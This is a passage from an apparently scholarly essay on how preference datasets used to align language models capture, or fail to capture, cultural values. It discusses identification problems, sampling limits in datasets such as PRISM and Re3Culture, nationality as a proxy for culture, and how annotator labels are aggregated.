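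But members of a community rarely all agree. Political philosophers use the term "internal minorities" for members whom their own group may mistreat, such as religious dissenters or, in many groups, women. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999), Susan Moller Okin argued that special rights for cultural groups can strengthen men's control over women, partly because older men often speak for the group. If the developer asks the village what a daughter owes, her father may answer for her. Even her own acceptance counts for less if she has never had an alternative, and adaptive preferences matter most in such cases.

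Borah and colleagues also tested language models on their situations. Mistral almost always chose the cultural norm, while Llama most often chose the personal preference. Country affected the models' choices more than age or gender did. The models gave more weight to personal preferences in Western, English-speaking and Latin American settings, and more weight to norms in East Asian, South Asian and Middle Eastern ones. If their advice to real users followed the same pattern, a woman in Karachi who wanted to depart from custom would get less support than a woman in Toronto with the same wish. Training models to follow confirmed local values could widen that gap, even if all those values were authentic.

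Defenders of community authority can reply that internal critics often appeal to values the group already recognises. The daughter might say that parents have a duty to think of their children's future. Respecting the community would then include taking her argument seriously, and a model could explain both sides as people in the village understand them. This reply is strong where such arguments exist, but weaker where members have learnt not to make them in public, because the arguments may then be missing from the data.

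Another reply is that outsiders who try to rescue people may not understand them either. In *Do Muslim Women Really Need Saving?*, Abu-Lughod examines how advocates of the American intervention in Afghanistan justified it as liberating Afghan women. She warns against reducing complicated history and politics to a simple figure such as "the Muslim woman". A developer who overrides local values for the daughter's sake may know as little about what she wants as the elders do. That is a reason to ask her, but it doesn't justify accepting the elders' answer.

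A compromise is to follow local values unless the user asks for something else. This protects a daughter who knows what she wants and is willing to say so. It does less for one who has never heard anyone question the payments, since she is unlikely to ask for a view she doesn't know exists.

Moral differences between cultures do not by themselves show that outsiders have no standing to criticise a community's values, though some people would say they do. That argument confuses descriptive relativism, the claim that groups have different moral codes, with moral relativism, the claim that what is right depends on a group's own code and that no code is more correct than another. The first can be true and the second false, because people may disagree about a question that has a correct answer, as they did for centuries about whether the Earth moves.

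Differences in practice may also come from different circumstances rather than different principles. In a place where old people have no pensions, sending wages home may be the only way a daughter can look after her parents, while in a place with pensions she may do them more good by visiting. Daughters in the two places could still agree entirely about what children owe their parents.

Kluckhohn thought that relativists were right about the diversity of moral codes but "quite wrongly concluded that there were no pan-human values". He wanted to balance relativism with universal standards on some broad and important issues. Evidence of shared values does not prove moral relativism false, since everyone could agree and be wrong. Moral disagreement is still relevant. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that ways of life explain it better than differing perceptions of objective values do, but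 his argument is about the best explanation and depends on more than the fact that codes differ.

Moral relativism would not support the argument from respect. The rule that everyone should respect other communities' values is a universal moral claim. If right and wrong depended on each group's code, developers whose society lacked that rule would have no duty to follow it. The argument needs a premise that holds across cultures, such as that people have an interest in directing their own lives.

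That premise applies to the daughter as much as to her village. It gives the developer good reason to build a model that understands the duty and can tell her how her parents and neighbours would probably react if she stopped paying, but it does not give the model authority to decide for her that she must keep paying.

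## What a choice between two responses reveals

A preference label can be evidence of a value only if the value affected the annotator's choice. Annotators respond to many qualities at once, including clarity, accuracy and warmth, but report only which response they prefer. A researcher studying values has to infer them from that choice alone.

### Quality and value in one choice

Take again the user who writes about a loss, and suppose that the religious condolence is warm and well written while the secular one is curt. The religious response's advantage over the other has two parts:

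advantage = quality + value fit

Quality covers the warmth and the writing. Value fit is positive for annotators whose values agree with the religious message and negative for those whose values conflict with it. If quality adds 2 for everyone, and value fit adds 1 in a devout group and subtracts 1 in a secular group, the religious response has an advantage of 3 in the devout group and 1 in the secular group. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a devout member picks it with probability 0.95 and a secular member with probability 0.73.

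Most people in both groups pick the same response, although the groups' values are opposed. If a developer keeps only each group's majority choice, the two groups' labels are identical. The secular group's label would train a reward model to score religious condolences higher, even though the group's members chose this response despite its religious content.

Percentages contain more information than majorities, but they don't solve the problem, because a rate of 0.73 shows only that the two parts add up to 1, which is true of many combinations.

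| Quality | Value fit | Advantage | Probability of choosing the religious response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0 | +1 | 1 | 0.73 |

Collecting more of the same judgments would measure the sum more precisely but would not separate its parts. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Carelessness is another possible explanation. If half of the devout annotators clicked at random, their group would also pick the religious response about 73 per cent of the time.

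### What better contrasts could recover

Defenders of preference data can reply that the problem is this pair of responses, not choices in general. A researcher could write a second pair in which the secular condolence is warm and the religious one is curt. Among the devout, the warm response has an advantage of 3 when it is religious and 1 when it is secular. Averaging these gives the effect of quality, 2, and halving their difference gives the effect of religious content, 1. For the secular group, the same calculation gives an effect of religious content of −1. Survey researchers use designs like this, called conjoint experiments, to learn which features of a product or political candidate matter to people.

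The reply is correct, so choices can in principle reveal which groups favour religious content. But both groups must judge the same pairs, the writers must change the religious content without changing the warmth, and enough people must take part. In this example, fifty people in each group would usually be enough to show that the two rates differ. If value fit were worth only 0.1 in either direction, the rates would be 87 and 89 per cent, and it would take about 1,900 people in each group for the gap to reach twice its standard error.

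Existing datasets weren't built for such comparisons. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so each prompt generally has one annotator. In Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues had at least ten people annotate each of 2,582 prompts. Ten choices are too few to estimate a percentage well, but researchers could pool choices across many prompts if they first worked out which value each response expresses.

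The YouGov survey that Zhang and colleagues ran alongside the dataset comes closer to a designed contrast. They selected responses that differed clearly along one scale of values but seemed equally plausible, so that quality would matter less. Researchers originally derived the two main scales from differences in a worldwide values survey, but the scales explained little of the variation between the five countries, and people within each country differed widely. On these prompts, at least, nationality only weakly predicts which response a person will pick.

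The prompts limit how far this result generalizes. They included requests for productivity hacks and a question about who the Normans were, and countries may well differ more on questions about marriage or religion. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may have judged the responses on something other than the intended values, and that people might apply different criteria to prompts they wrote themselves.

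Even if two responses differ in only one feature, people's choices between them show only whether they favour that feature, not why. People who choose a religious condolence may do so out of faith or politeness.

### The responses on offer

Annotators cannot show a preference for a response they never see. Zhang and colleagues compare them to a person who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit, but has to choose between an apple and a banana. Candidate responses usually come from language models whose answers tend to favour similar values, so few sets include a response that favours traditional values. Responses that put economic and physical security first appeared, on average, in only 30 per cent of sets of four.

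To find out how much this matters for training, the researchers removed mixed motives by replacing PRISM's annotators with a language model, which picked the response in each pair that was closer to one specified value, such as tradition. Apart from the language model's mistakes, every label therefore expressed that value. The researchers then trained models on the labels and checked whether the models' answers had moved towards it.

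Models fine-tuned on choices between PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 language models, expressed the chosen value better than the untuned models only about as often as chance would predict. The judge chose solely by that value, but the responses differed too little for the models to learn much from its choices. Human annotators also care about accuracy and style, so their choices between the same pairs would probably reveal even less about their values.

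Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of response in a set makes similar responses less likely. A simple way to do this is to ask one model for four diverse responses at once, as they did for Community Alignment. The method made traditional responses much more common and raised the share of sets with a response that put security first to 53 per cent. Models fine-tuned on the new pairs beat the untuned ones in about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. A single model prompted in this way gave better training data than 21 models sampled independently, so the models could already write such responses but seldom did so by default.

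The same automatic judge labelled the pairs and scored the results. On a hand-labelled sample from PRISM, it was right 86 per cent of the time for one scale and 78 per cent for the other. Because it judged every version of the data, its errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap between the sampling methods. The gap is strong evidence that the choice of responses limits what a preference dataset can contain.

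It is weaker evidence that the remedy makes values visible. The model that writes the responses also determines what counts as diverse, and the researchers measured diversity on only two scales. A value that neither the model nor the scales cover could still be missing from every set. Responses written to express different values may also differ in tone, length or detail, which brings back the identification problem.

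In an exploratory study with about 200 people from each of the five countries, Zhang and colleagues invited anyone who found none of the responses suitable to describe a better one. Offering annotators the same option in a preference dataset would separate the responses they liked from those they only disliked least.

### How often people mention values

The identification argument shows that quality could outweigh values in a choice, but not how often it does. PRISM offers some evidence of how often, because participants commented at the end of each conversation. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, analysed 775 conversations by 200 participants. They used only conversations about values or contested subjects, where values were more likely to appear than in the rest of PRISM.

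A language model, GPT-5.4, listed all the reasons given in each comment. Helpfulness appeared in 55.7 per cent of the comments, factual content in 29.5 per cent, and fluent writing in 17.4 per cent. Only 11.4 per cent mentioned agreement with the participant's values or cultural perspective, slightly fewer than the 11.7 per cent that praised a response for presenting several viewpoints.

This is good evidence that people who explain their preferences talk mostly about quality, even when the subject is contentious. It is weaker evidence of why they chose one response over another. Yao and colleagues told the model to list only reasons that the comment supported, and they say that the result is not a causal account of the preference. People often leave out what they take for granted, so a devout participant might call a religious answer "helpful" without mentioning faith, and the model would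 count the comment under helpfulness. The comments also concerned whole conversations, so a participant could have chosen one response because of a value and written about something else. Values could therefore have influenced well over 11.4 per cent of choices.

Yao and colleagues then asked whether people mention values more often when the values in the two responses differ more. They used GPT-5.4 to extract the values in each response, measured the distance between the two sets, and divided the conversations into four groups by that distance. From the smallest distance to the largest, the share of comments that mentioned values was 5.7, 15.5, 13.9 and 10.4 per cent. They conclude that even a large difference in values may stay secondary to helpfulness or style.

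The numbers are too small to support much of this. They correspond to about 11, 30, 27 and 20 conversations, so the decline after the second group could be chance. The method also assigned the maximum distance whenever only one response expressed a value, so a moral answer paired with a plain factual one counted as an extreme difference even though no values conflicted. Many such pairs in the last group would lower its percentage. The rise from the first group to the second is larger, as we would expect if values influenced some choices.

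### The same answer from different values

Yao and colleagues think researchers should ask people for their values directly, and they built the Re3Culture dataset to do so. It covers more than 700 participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with over 150 from each. They checked that each participant had a lasting connection to the culture, using evidence such as nationality, length of residence, main language, family background and the culture the person identified with.

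Each participant chose a topic, such as family or work, and wrote three to five principles about how people ought to behave. They then picked a question on the topic from a prepared collection, which they could use only if they rated it at least 4 out of 5 for importance to their culture, distinctiveness and plausibility in real life. They ranked the values that mattered for the question, wrote an answer guided by that ranking, and listed inappropriate responses. The dataset contains more than 20,000 principles and answers to over 6,000 such questions.

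The rankings show that people can agree on an answer for different reasons. One question was whether, during a heatwave, neighbours should press residents to set their air conditioning to 25°C or leave it to personal choice. Two participants from Singapore favoured personal choice. One ranked educating people with facts first and the responsible use of resources second, while the other ranked respect for people's freedom to choose their own lives first.

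In another case, a participant from Singapore and one from China agreed that media companies should be accountable for spreading misinformation. The first was concerned with accurate information, while the second prioritized public safety and social order. A preference label would record agreement in both cases.

Yao and colleagues searched for pairs of similar answers with different value rankings and present the results as illustrations, so these cases show that such pairs exist but not that they are common. Ranking one value first also doesn't mean rejecting the other person's value. The two Singaporeans may each care about both freedom and electricity.

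Still, the reason behind an answer affects what a model should learn from it. If the power supply were about to fail, the participant concerned with resources might accept pressure from neighbours, while the one concerned with freedom might still object. A developer could not predict from their matching labels alone which participant would change their mind.

### General values and particular situations

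Researchers could instead measure people's values with a questionnaire and work out which responses fit them. Re3Culture's participants completed a standard questionnaire, based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, that scores each person on ten broad values, including tradition, conformity, security and self-direction. Yao and colleagues compared these scores with how the same people had ranked values for particular questions. The scores correctly predicted which of two values a person had ranked higher about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

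The scores carried some information, since other people's questionnaires did worse the more they differed from the participant's own. But priorities changed with the subject. On average, participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction in questions about law, rights and social justice (0.201 against 0.153, where all ten weights add up to 1), but far less in questions about personal life choices (0.115 against 0.361). Someone can consistently think that people should obey the law and choose their own careers.

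The method may partly explain the weak result. A language model assigned each value that participants had ranked to one of the ten broad values. A principle such as caring for one's parents could reasonably go under tradition, conformity or benevolence, and every wrong assignment would push the figure towards 50. General values may therefore bear on particular judgments more than the result suggests. The result is still a warning for datasets such as PLURAL, which was built by turning answers to a different survey into preference pairs. That process also required inferring from general answers which response a person would favour in a specific situation.

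In the tasks, participants separately reported what they thought their community expected and what they personally considered right. The two sets of answers were similar but not the same. Yao and colleagues point out that cultural datasets usually leave this distinction unclear. An annotator whose own view differs from the local norm may not know which to express, and a researcher cannot tell from the label which one the annotator expressed.

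Having both people's personal answers and their reports about their community helps apply the definition of an authentic cultural value, which requires sincerity and recognition by others. A value that people say they hold and expect their community to endorse is a better candidate than one that appears only in their personal answers. It is still only a candidate, because people may misjudge what their neighbours think, and Yao and colleagues note that reports about a community can reproduce stereotypes or lag behind changes in its members' beliefs.

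In the questionnaires, demographic groups within one culture, defined for instance by age, gender or region, also differed almost as much as the cultures did. The average difference on the ten values was 0.306 points between groups and 0.354 between cultures, on a scale from 0 to 5. Some of the difference within cultures is probably noise, because dividing 150 people by region or age leaves small groups with unreliable averages. The difference between cultures might also be larger in a comparison with Brazil or Nigeria, since all four societies are Asian and three share Confucian influences. Even so, the figures give little support to treating one country's annotators as interchangeable.

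### Choices without a settled preference

The examples so far assume that annotators have a preference to report, even if its source is unclear. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many don't, drawing on research into opinion surveys, where people regularly answer questions on which they have no view. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many respondents gave almost random answers when asked the same political question again months later. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the pattern of answers can change greatly once "I don't know" is an option.

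A person with a constructed preference does have reasons, but assembles them on the spot. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often build a preference when someone asks for it, from whatever considerations are prominent at that moment. They may judge a treatment differently if they hear that 90 per cent of patients survive than if they hear that 10 per cent die. They may also choose one option over another but give the rejected option a higher rating. So when researchers turn PRISM's ratings into pairs, the higher-rated response may not be the one the person would have chosen directly.

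Ghafouri and colleagues think that constructed preferences still carry some information. If a person picks one response in 75 per cent of contexts, we can reasonably say they weakly prefer it. Non-attitudes carry no information, and adding more of them to a dataset doesn't help.

The researchers looked for both in PRISM by finding 683 cases in which one participant had rated nearly identical material twice. In 136 of them (20 per cent), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. They then classified 44 of these 136 cases in which the prompt, response and model were exactly the same both times. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences and four to errors such as careless reading, and judged one to be a genuine view that had not yet settled.

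One participant typed "Hello" on three occasions, received the same short greeting each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers see no basis for a preference. Another participant asked whether Kanye was a good role model and rated the same neutral reply 87 once and 54 another time. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, and the researchers suppose the participant noticed a different aspect each time.

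The classification is speculative because it rests mainly on the content, not on the participants' stated reasons. The 44 cases were also all selected for their inconsistent ratings, so they don't show that 57 per cent of PRISM's ratings are non-attitudes. Participants saw up to four responses at a time, so the greeting may have looked poor beside a livelier one and good beside a malfunction. Its ratings could then vary widely while the order within each set still made sense.

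A second dataset, PluriHarms, suggests that inconsistency may not average out in a large sample. Its annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. When two prompts meant the same thing in different words, 16.7 per cent of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request worded differently.

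The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. The link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be partly arithmetical, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if careless or uncertain people tend to rate in one direction, a bigger sample will reproduce that tendency. A difference between two countries could then reflect how many annotators in each had no settled view.

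Ghafouri and colleagues do expect judgments to be stable when one response is clearly better, and when annotators agree about what they are judging. A genuine preference should last over time, survive a change of wording, predict what the person does and fit their related attitudes. They are least confident in judgments that are ambiguous, unfamiliar or about values, such as whether an answer is politically neutral, appropriate or emotionally supportive.

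If they are right, preference labels are most reliable when a difference in quality decides the choice and least reliable when values might decide it. This is a problem especially for the claim that preference datasets can represent a culture's values. A developer who discarded every unstable label would have cleaner data, but much of it would be about accuracy and clarity.

An unstable choice doesn't prove that the annotator lacks a value, though. The factory worker who sends her wages home may firmly believe that grown children should support their parents, yet never have considered what a chatbot should tell a stranger about it. She might pick the dutiful response one week and the other the next because she is unsure how her belief applies to an unfamiliar task. Conversely, an annotator who always prefers the shorter answer would be consistent without revealing any cultural value. Repeating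 questions can identify labels that mean little, but it can't show which of the remaining labels express values.

### Asking for reasons

If different reasons can lead to the same choice, an obvious step is to ask people for theirs. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) support this on philosophical grounds in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, arguing that preferences don't adequately represent what people value and leave out the "thick" meaning of values. Someone who calls a reply disrespectful, for instance, both describes and condemns it, but a record that they chose the other reply doesn't preserve the description or the condemnation.

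Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that values may be incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be weighed on a common scale. The sum of quality and value fit would then be only an approximation. A believer, for example, might reject a response that mocks their faith however well written it is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles and negotiated by the people affected, instead of simply satisfying preferences. Their point that a choice is an incomplete record of the reasons behind it does not depend on accepting that proposal.

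*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) turned the idea into a procedure. A chatbot interviews people about how a language model should respond to a difficult message, such as a request for advice about abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to and why, and summarises the answer on a card that they can correct. For the condolence, one card might list whether the mourner finds comfort in prayer, and another whether the model's words sound sincere. The cards would then separate faith from warmth, two motives that a label combines.

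Participants then compare cards and judge whether a person who moved from one value to another would have become wiser. In a trial with 500 Americans, 89 per cent said the process had represented them well. This is encouraging, but it does not prove that a card describes what guides a person's choices. The chatbot supplies much of the wording and may offer a neater value than the one the person held before the interview.

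The rankings in Re3Culture make it possible to check more directly whether reasons and answers fit together. A language model rated 95.3 per cent of participants' answers as consistent with the values they had ranked. Some agreement was inevitable, because participants wrote their answers to follow the ranking. When Yao and colleagues swapped the first two values in each ranking, the model still rated 84.5 per cent of the answers as consistent. The order made some difference, but most answers would have suited either order.

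Researchers can also ask annotators to explain a choice immediately after making it, as Zhang and colleagues did for part of Community Alignment. One annotator preferred a response "for its measured advice and recognizing each child develops at their own pace". The annotator is first praising the quality of the advice, but the remark about pace might express a value about how adults should treat children, or merely agreement with a fact about development. To find out, a researcher would have to ask a further question, such as whether the annotator would criticise a parent who pushed a child to keep up with others.

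Further questions help only if people know why they chose. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers were asked which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They favoured the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. An annotator who picks a response because it came first, or because it looked more thorough, might likewise sincerely attribute the choice to a value.

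People may adjust the reasons they give, as well as their choices, to what they think a company expects. For example, an annotator who fears seeming backward may avoid mentioning tradition. Shared assumptions are also easy to miss, because people seldom state what everyone around them already accepts.

An inaccurate explanation can still be informative, because people tend to give reasons they expect others to accept. If an annotator chose the religious condolence for its warmth but says she chose it because of her faith, her explanation is poor evidence of her motive. It may be better evidence that people around her consider faith a good reason, but a researcher would have to ask them to be sure.

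## Who supplies the judgments

Even if every annotator gave her true reasons, a researcher would know only the reasons of the people who took part. To generalize from their labels to Chileans or Mexicans, the researcher has to assume that the annotators resemble the people who did not take part, and that the country is the right group to draw conclusions about.

### How PRISM found its participants

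Kirk and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where people complete academic studies for pay. They accepted only fluent English speakers living in the country of their birth, a residence rule meant to avoid a sample of expatriates. For the seven countries that Oh and colleagues later used, the table shows how many people on Prolific met these conditions and how many residents PRISM includes. The last column applies Oh and colleagues' rule of reserving about 15 per cent of each country's participants for testing.

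| Country | Eligible people on Prolific | Residents in PRISM | Approximate number in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 6,584 | 86 | 13 |
| New Zealand | 389 | 77 | 12 |
| Australia | 1,550 | 72 | 11 |
| Mexico | 1,943 | 67 | 10 |
| Chile | 416 | 65 | 10 |
| Israel | 272 | 61 | 9 |
| Canada | 3,031 | 54 | 8 |

Oh and colleagues kept countries with more than 20 respondents, and all seven pass that threshold easily. But the study's results on how well a model predicts Mexican preferences are based on the choices of about ten people.

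The requirements for taking part exclude some groups more than others. Where most people speak another language at home, those fluent in English tend to have many years of schooling and office jobs. The consent form also included an instruction to use a laptop or desktop computer, which excludes anyone who has only a phone. The factory worker who sends her wages home would have needed fluent English, a computer and more than an hour to spare, and her parents and neighbours would probably have been even harder to recruit.

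The birthplace rule excludes immigrants, even those who have lived in a country for most of their lives. In New Zealand it reduced the pool of fluent English speakers by almost a quarter, from 511 to 389. Prolific's records were sometimes out of date or wrong, and 12 per cent of PRISM's participants turned out to live outside their country of birth. Kirk and colleagues kept them in the dataset.

Across PRISM, 59 per cent of participants had a university degree, and only 19 of the 1,500 had no more than primary schooling. Half were non-religious. The large British and American samples affect these totals, so the totals don't describe the Chileans or Mexicans in particular. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their sample and call the general problem the "tyranny of the (English-speaking) crowdworker".

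About 99 per cent of the text in PRISM is in English. Oh and colleagues warn against assuming that their models also predict preferences in Spanish in Chile and Mexico, or in Hebrew in Israel. Some preferences cannot appear in English. A Spanish-speaking chatbot has to address a grieving user with the familiar "tú" or the formal "usted", and the choice can seem warm, cold or disrespectful. English has only "you", so comparisons between English responses cannot show which form a Mexican user would want.

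Kirk and colleagues collected all their data in one month, from late November to late December 2023. Participants talked about Christmas and about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Israeli participants took part during the war in Gaza, and some of their choices may reflect those weeks more than lasting values.

### Nine annotators for three cultures

Guo and colleagues avoided the language problem in CARE because their annotators worked in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. But they had far fewer annotators. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese native speakers did the main rating, and they seem to have been the same international college students who wrote the new questions about social norms.

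Students abroad have an advantage as judges of their home culture because people who have just moved to another country notice customs that people at home take for granted. But they are usually young and educated, and they or their families could often afford the move. A sample of these students leaves out people who never left, as well as most older people and manual workers. The students may also describe their home culture mainly by how it differs from the country where they now live.

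Nine other people checked the ratings on 75 questions each. Four were Chinese, four were Japanese and only one was Arab. Their close agreement with the main annotators suggests that the ratings were not careless or eccentric, but it is weak evidence of how people with different backgrounds would answer, especially across the more than twenty countries of the Arab world.

In CARE's defence, its annotators judged whether answers were culturally appropriate, and a few well-informed people may be enough for rules that nearly everyone knows. Five Japanese students can probably say what a guest should bring to a wedding, but they are less likely to represent the country's views on whether a wife should give up her job when her parents-in-law fall ill, because generations and families may disagree.

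### How much a small sample can tell

Suppose that 20 people from one country compare the same two responses and 12 of them prefer the first. The sample share is 60 per cent, but another 20 people might have split differently. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true share in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. One standard method, the Wilson interval, uses the formula

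(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the sample share, n the number of people and z is 1.96. With p at 0.6 and n at 20, the interval runs from about 39 to 78 per cent. The first response could be the choice of a clear minority or of more than three-quarters of the population.

If all 65 Chilean residents in PRISM had judged this pair and 60 per cent had preferred the first response, the interval would run from 48 to 71 per cent. Comparing countries is harder because both figures are uncertain. With samples the size of Chile's and Mexico's, two shares near 50 per cent would have to differ by about 17 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so even samples this small are usually unavailable for any one question.

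A developer might reply that each participant supplies many labels. This helps less than it seems to, because one person's labels tend to resemble each other. Someone who dislikes long answers, for example, will reject them on every subject. If N is the total number of labels, m the number from each person and ρ (rho) the correlation between labels from the same person, the number of independent labels that would carry the same information is

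N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 20 people provide 900 labels, m is 45 labels per person. If ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 5.4, and the 900 labels are equivalent to about 167 independent ones. The table compares this with other ways of collecting labels at the same correlation.

| Total labels | People | Labels per person | Equivalent independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 20 | 45 | 167 |
| 1,800 | 20 | 90 | 182 |
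| 900 | 40 | 22.5 | 286 |
| 900 | 900 | 1 | 900 |

Assuming a correlation of 0.1 between labels from the same person, 900 labels from 20 people are equivalent to about 167 independent labels. Doubling the number of labels from the same people adds only 15 to that figure, whereas spreading the original 900 over twice as many people adds 119. The 20 people could never supply the equivalent of more than 200 independent labels, however many they produced. If the correlation were 0.3, the original 900 labels would be equivalent to only 63.

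This affects how much one can conclude from the country results of Oh and colleagues. Mexico showed the largest advantage for filtering with the global reward model over training on random subsets, 64.75 per cent against 56.56. The published Mexican percentages are consistent with a test set of 122 pairs, so the advantage amounts to about ten pairs, judged by roughly ten people at most. One or two participants with unusual tastes could account for much of it. The study's margins of error don't cover this possibility, because they measure only how much the results varied when each model was trained three times with the data in a different order. A different set of Mexican participants might have changed the result far more.

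### What a larger sample would leave open

The formulas also assume random sampling, which nobody used in these seven countries. Suppose 60 per cent of the people Prolific can reach in a country prefer a response, but only 40 per cent of everyone else does. If Prolific can reach 5 per cent of the population, the true national share is 41 per cent. Recruiting thousands more people through the site would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be close to 60 per cent.

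A random sample of the whole population would solve that problem. If 10,000 randomly chosen Brazilians compared the religious and secular condolences in Portuguese, the margin of error would be about one percentage point. But their reasons for choosing would be as mixed as those of a smaller group.

Random sampling also separates people from those who know them, so it can't show whether others recognise their reasons. Ten thousand Brazilians answering alone can each report a choice, but few will ever have had to justify themselves to anyone else in the sample. A village or congregation would represent Brazil less well, but a researcher there could see which reasons people accept from one another.

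### The country as a stand-in for a culture

Researchers argued about national samples long before they trained language models on them. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede used more than 100,000 questionnaires from IBM employees to score countries on dimensions such as individualism. Brendan McSweeney criticized the method in *Hofstede's Model of National Cultural Differences and Their Consequences* (2002). He pointed out that fifteen of the countries had fewer than 200 respondents, and that IBM's employees were hardly typical of their countries. His main objection was that the argument was circular, because Hofstede could treat the average answer of one company's staff as national only if he already assumed that each country had one culture, present in any group of its people.

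Hofstede replied that IBM's staff did similar work for the same company, so nationality was the most likely source of the differences between them. He accepted that nations were not ideal units for studying culture but argued that they were often the only ones available. Defenders of PRISM could make a similar argument, since its Chilean and Mexican participants did the same task on the same website. Using similar samples makes the comparison between participants fairer, but fluent English speakers in two countries may resemble each other more than they resemble their neighbours.

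In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) reviewed the limitations reported in 57 papers on language technology and culture, and found that many researchers who build cultural datasets share these doubts. Researchers used nationality to define cultures in 36 per cent of the papers, and in 28 per cent they said that their chosen category was too coarse to capture variation within groups. Some also worried that they had mistaken individual preferences for cultural ones.

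Zhou and colleagues think the problem lies in the theory as well as the data. They draw on sociolinguistics, the study of language in society. Researchers in that field first sorted speakers by broad categories such as class and gender, then used ethnography to find the categories that mattered to the speakers themselves, and later studied how people express identities in different situations. On this view, a Mexican woman may speak as a Mexican in one conversation and as a nurse, a Catholic or a daughter in others.

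Their account also suggests that asking people about their country can change what they report. In the American Midwest, people call a fizzy drink "pop". Using the word is evidence of where a speaker comes from, but the belief that Midwesterners say "pop" is also cultural knowledge, which people can repeat or joke about whether or not they use the word. An annotator who thinks that researchers want a Mexican perspective might choose the response that sounds most Mexican, even if she would not want it herself. Her label would then record a shared image of Mexicans, which is part of the culture but poor evidence of what she values.

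There is still a good case for using countries as a first approximation. People in one country usually live under the same laws and share some schooling and news media. Developers often release products by country, and census figures let researchers check who is missing from a sample. Zhou and colleagues describe nationality as a tractable way to cover many cultures. Country is probably the best category for questions about public holidays or how to register a birth, though religion or region may be better for questions about how to mourn.

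Researchers can test whether country is a useful way to group preference labels by checking whether a new participant's country improves predictions more than their age, religion or region does. The existing evidence is mixed. Kirk and colleagues found that one chatbot ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. But they also found that rankings from random samples of 100 people were very unstable, and only 60 participants came from Asia. In Re3Culture, age groups, regions and other groups within a culture differed almost as much as the four cultures did.

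Countries also aren't independent examples of culture. Australia, Canada and New Zealand share a language and much history with Britain and with each other. Oh and colleagues treated all three as minorities and compared them with a majority that included Britain. A preference that Australians and New Zealanders share may have the same origin in both places, so finding it in both doesn't count as two independent confirmations.

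Zhou and colleagues recommend calling much of this work localization, which means adapting a product to its users in a particular place. A bank in Mexico City could learn how its customers want a chatbot to address them without deciding what Mexican culture is. National labels can support that modest aim much more easily than they can support a claim about a culture's values.

### How a single label hides disagreement

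When several annotators judge the same response, developers often combine their answers into one label. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested how this affects models trained on the combined labels. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five responses to prompts about gender. Participants used a five-point scale to show how strongly they agreed that each response was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, stereotyped or helpful. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses, with about three people judging each response.

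Raters disagreed in 85.3 per cent of cases. This figure overstates the disagreement because it counts even the difference between a 4 and a 5, and three people choosing ratings at random would differ 96 per cent of the time. Better evidence of real variation is that agreement on toxicity was low even among people of the same gender, ethnicity or political orientation (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44).

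Some ratings did differ by group. Ali and colleagues estimate that men rated responses 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants did. Their statistical model included country, but the significant differences they report are by gender, age, politics and ethnicity. A researcher who grouped the ratings only by country would have missed these differences.

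They then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, combining the raters' answers in five ways. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, scored the trained models' responses for toxicity. The table shows what each method would keep if three people rated a response 1, 1 and 5, and how much the toxicity score fell compared with an untrained model's.

| Method | What remains of 1, 1 and 5 | Change in toxicity |
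|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 1, 1 and 5 | −0.242 |
| Average and round | 2 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1 | −0.158 |
| Use the first rating | 1 or 5 | −0.146 |
| Keep only full agreement | Nothing | −0.039 |

In this example, a majority vote discards the rating of the person who found the response highly toxic. Averaging takes her rating into account but produces a score that nobody gave. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than a majority vote did, which Ali and colleagues take as evidence that disagreement contains useful information.

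The amount of data may explain part of the result. Requiring full agreement leaves only about 260 of the 1,761 responses, so the model has much less training data. But averaging did much better than majority voting, even though both give at most one label per response. Unless tied votes removed many responses, averaging probably did better because it retains some information about the minority's ratings.

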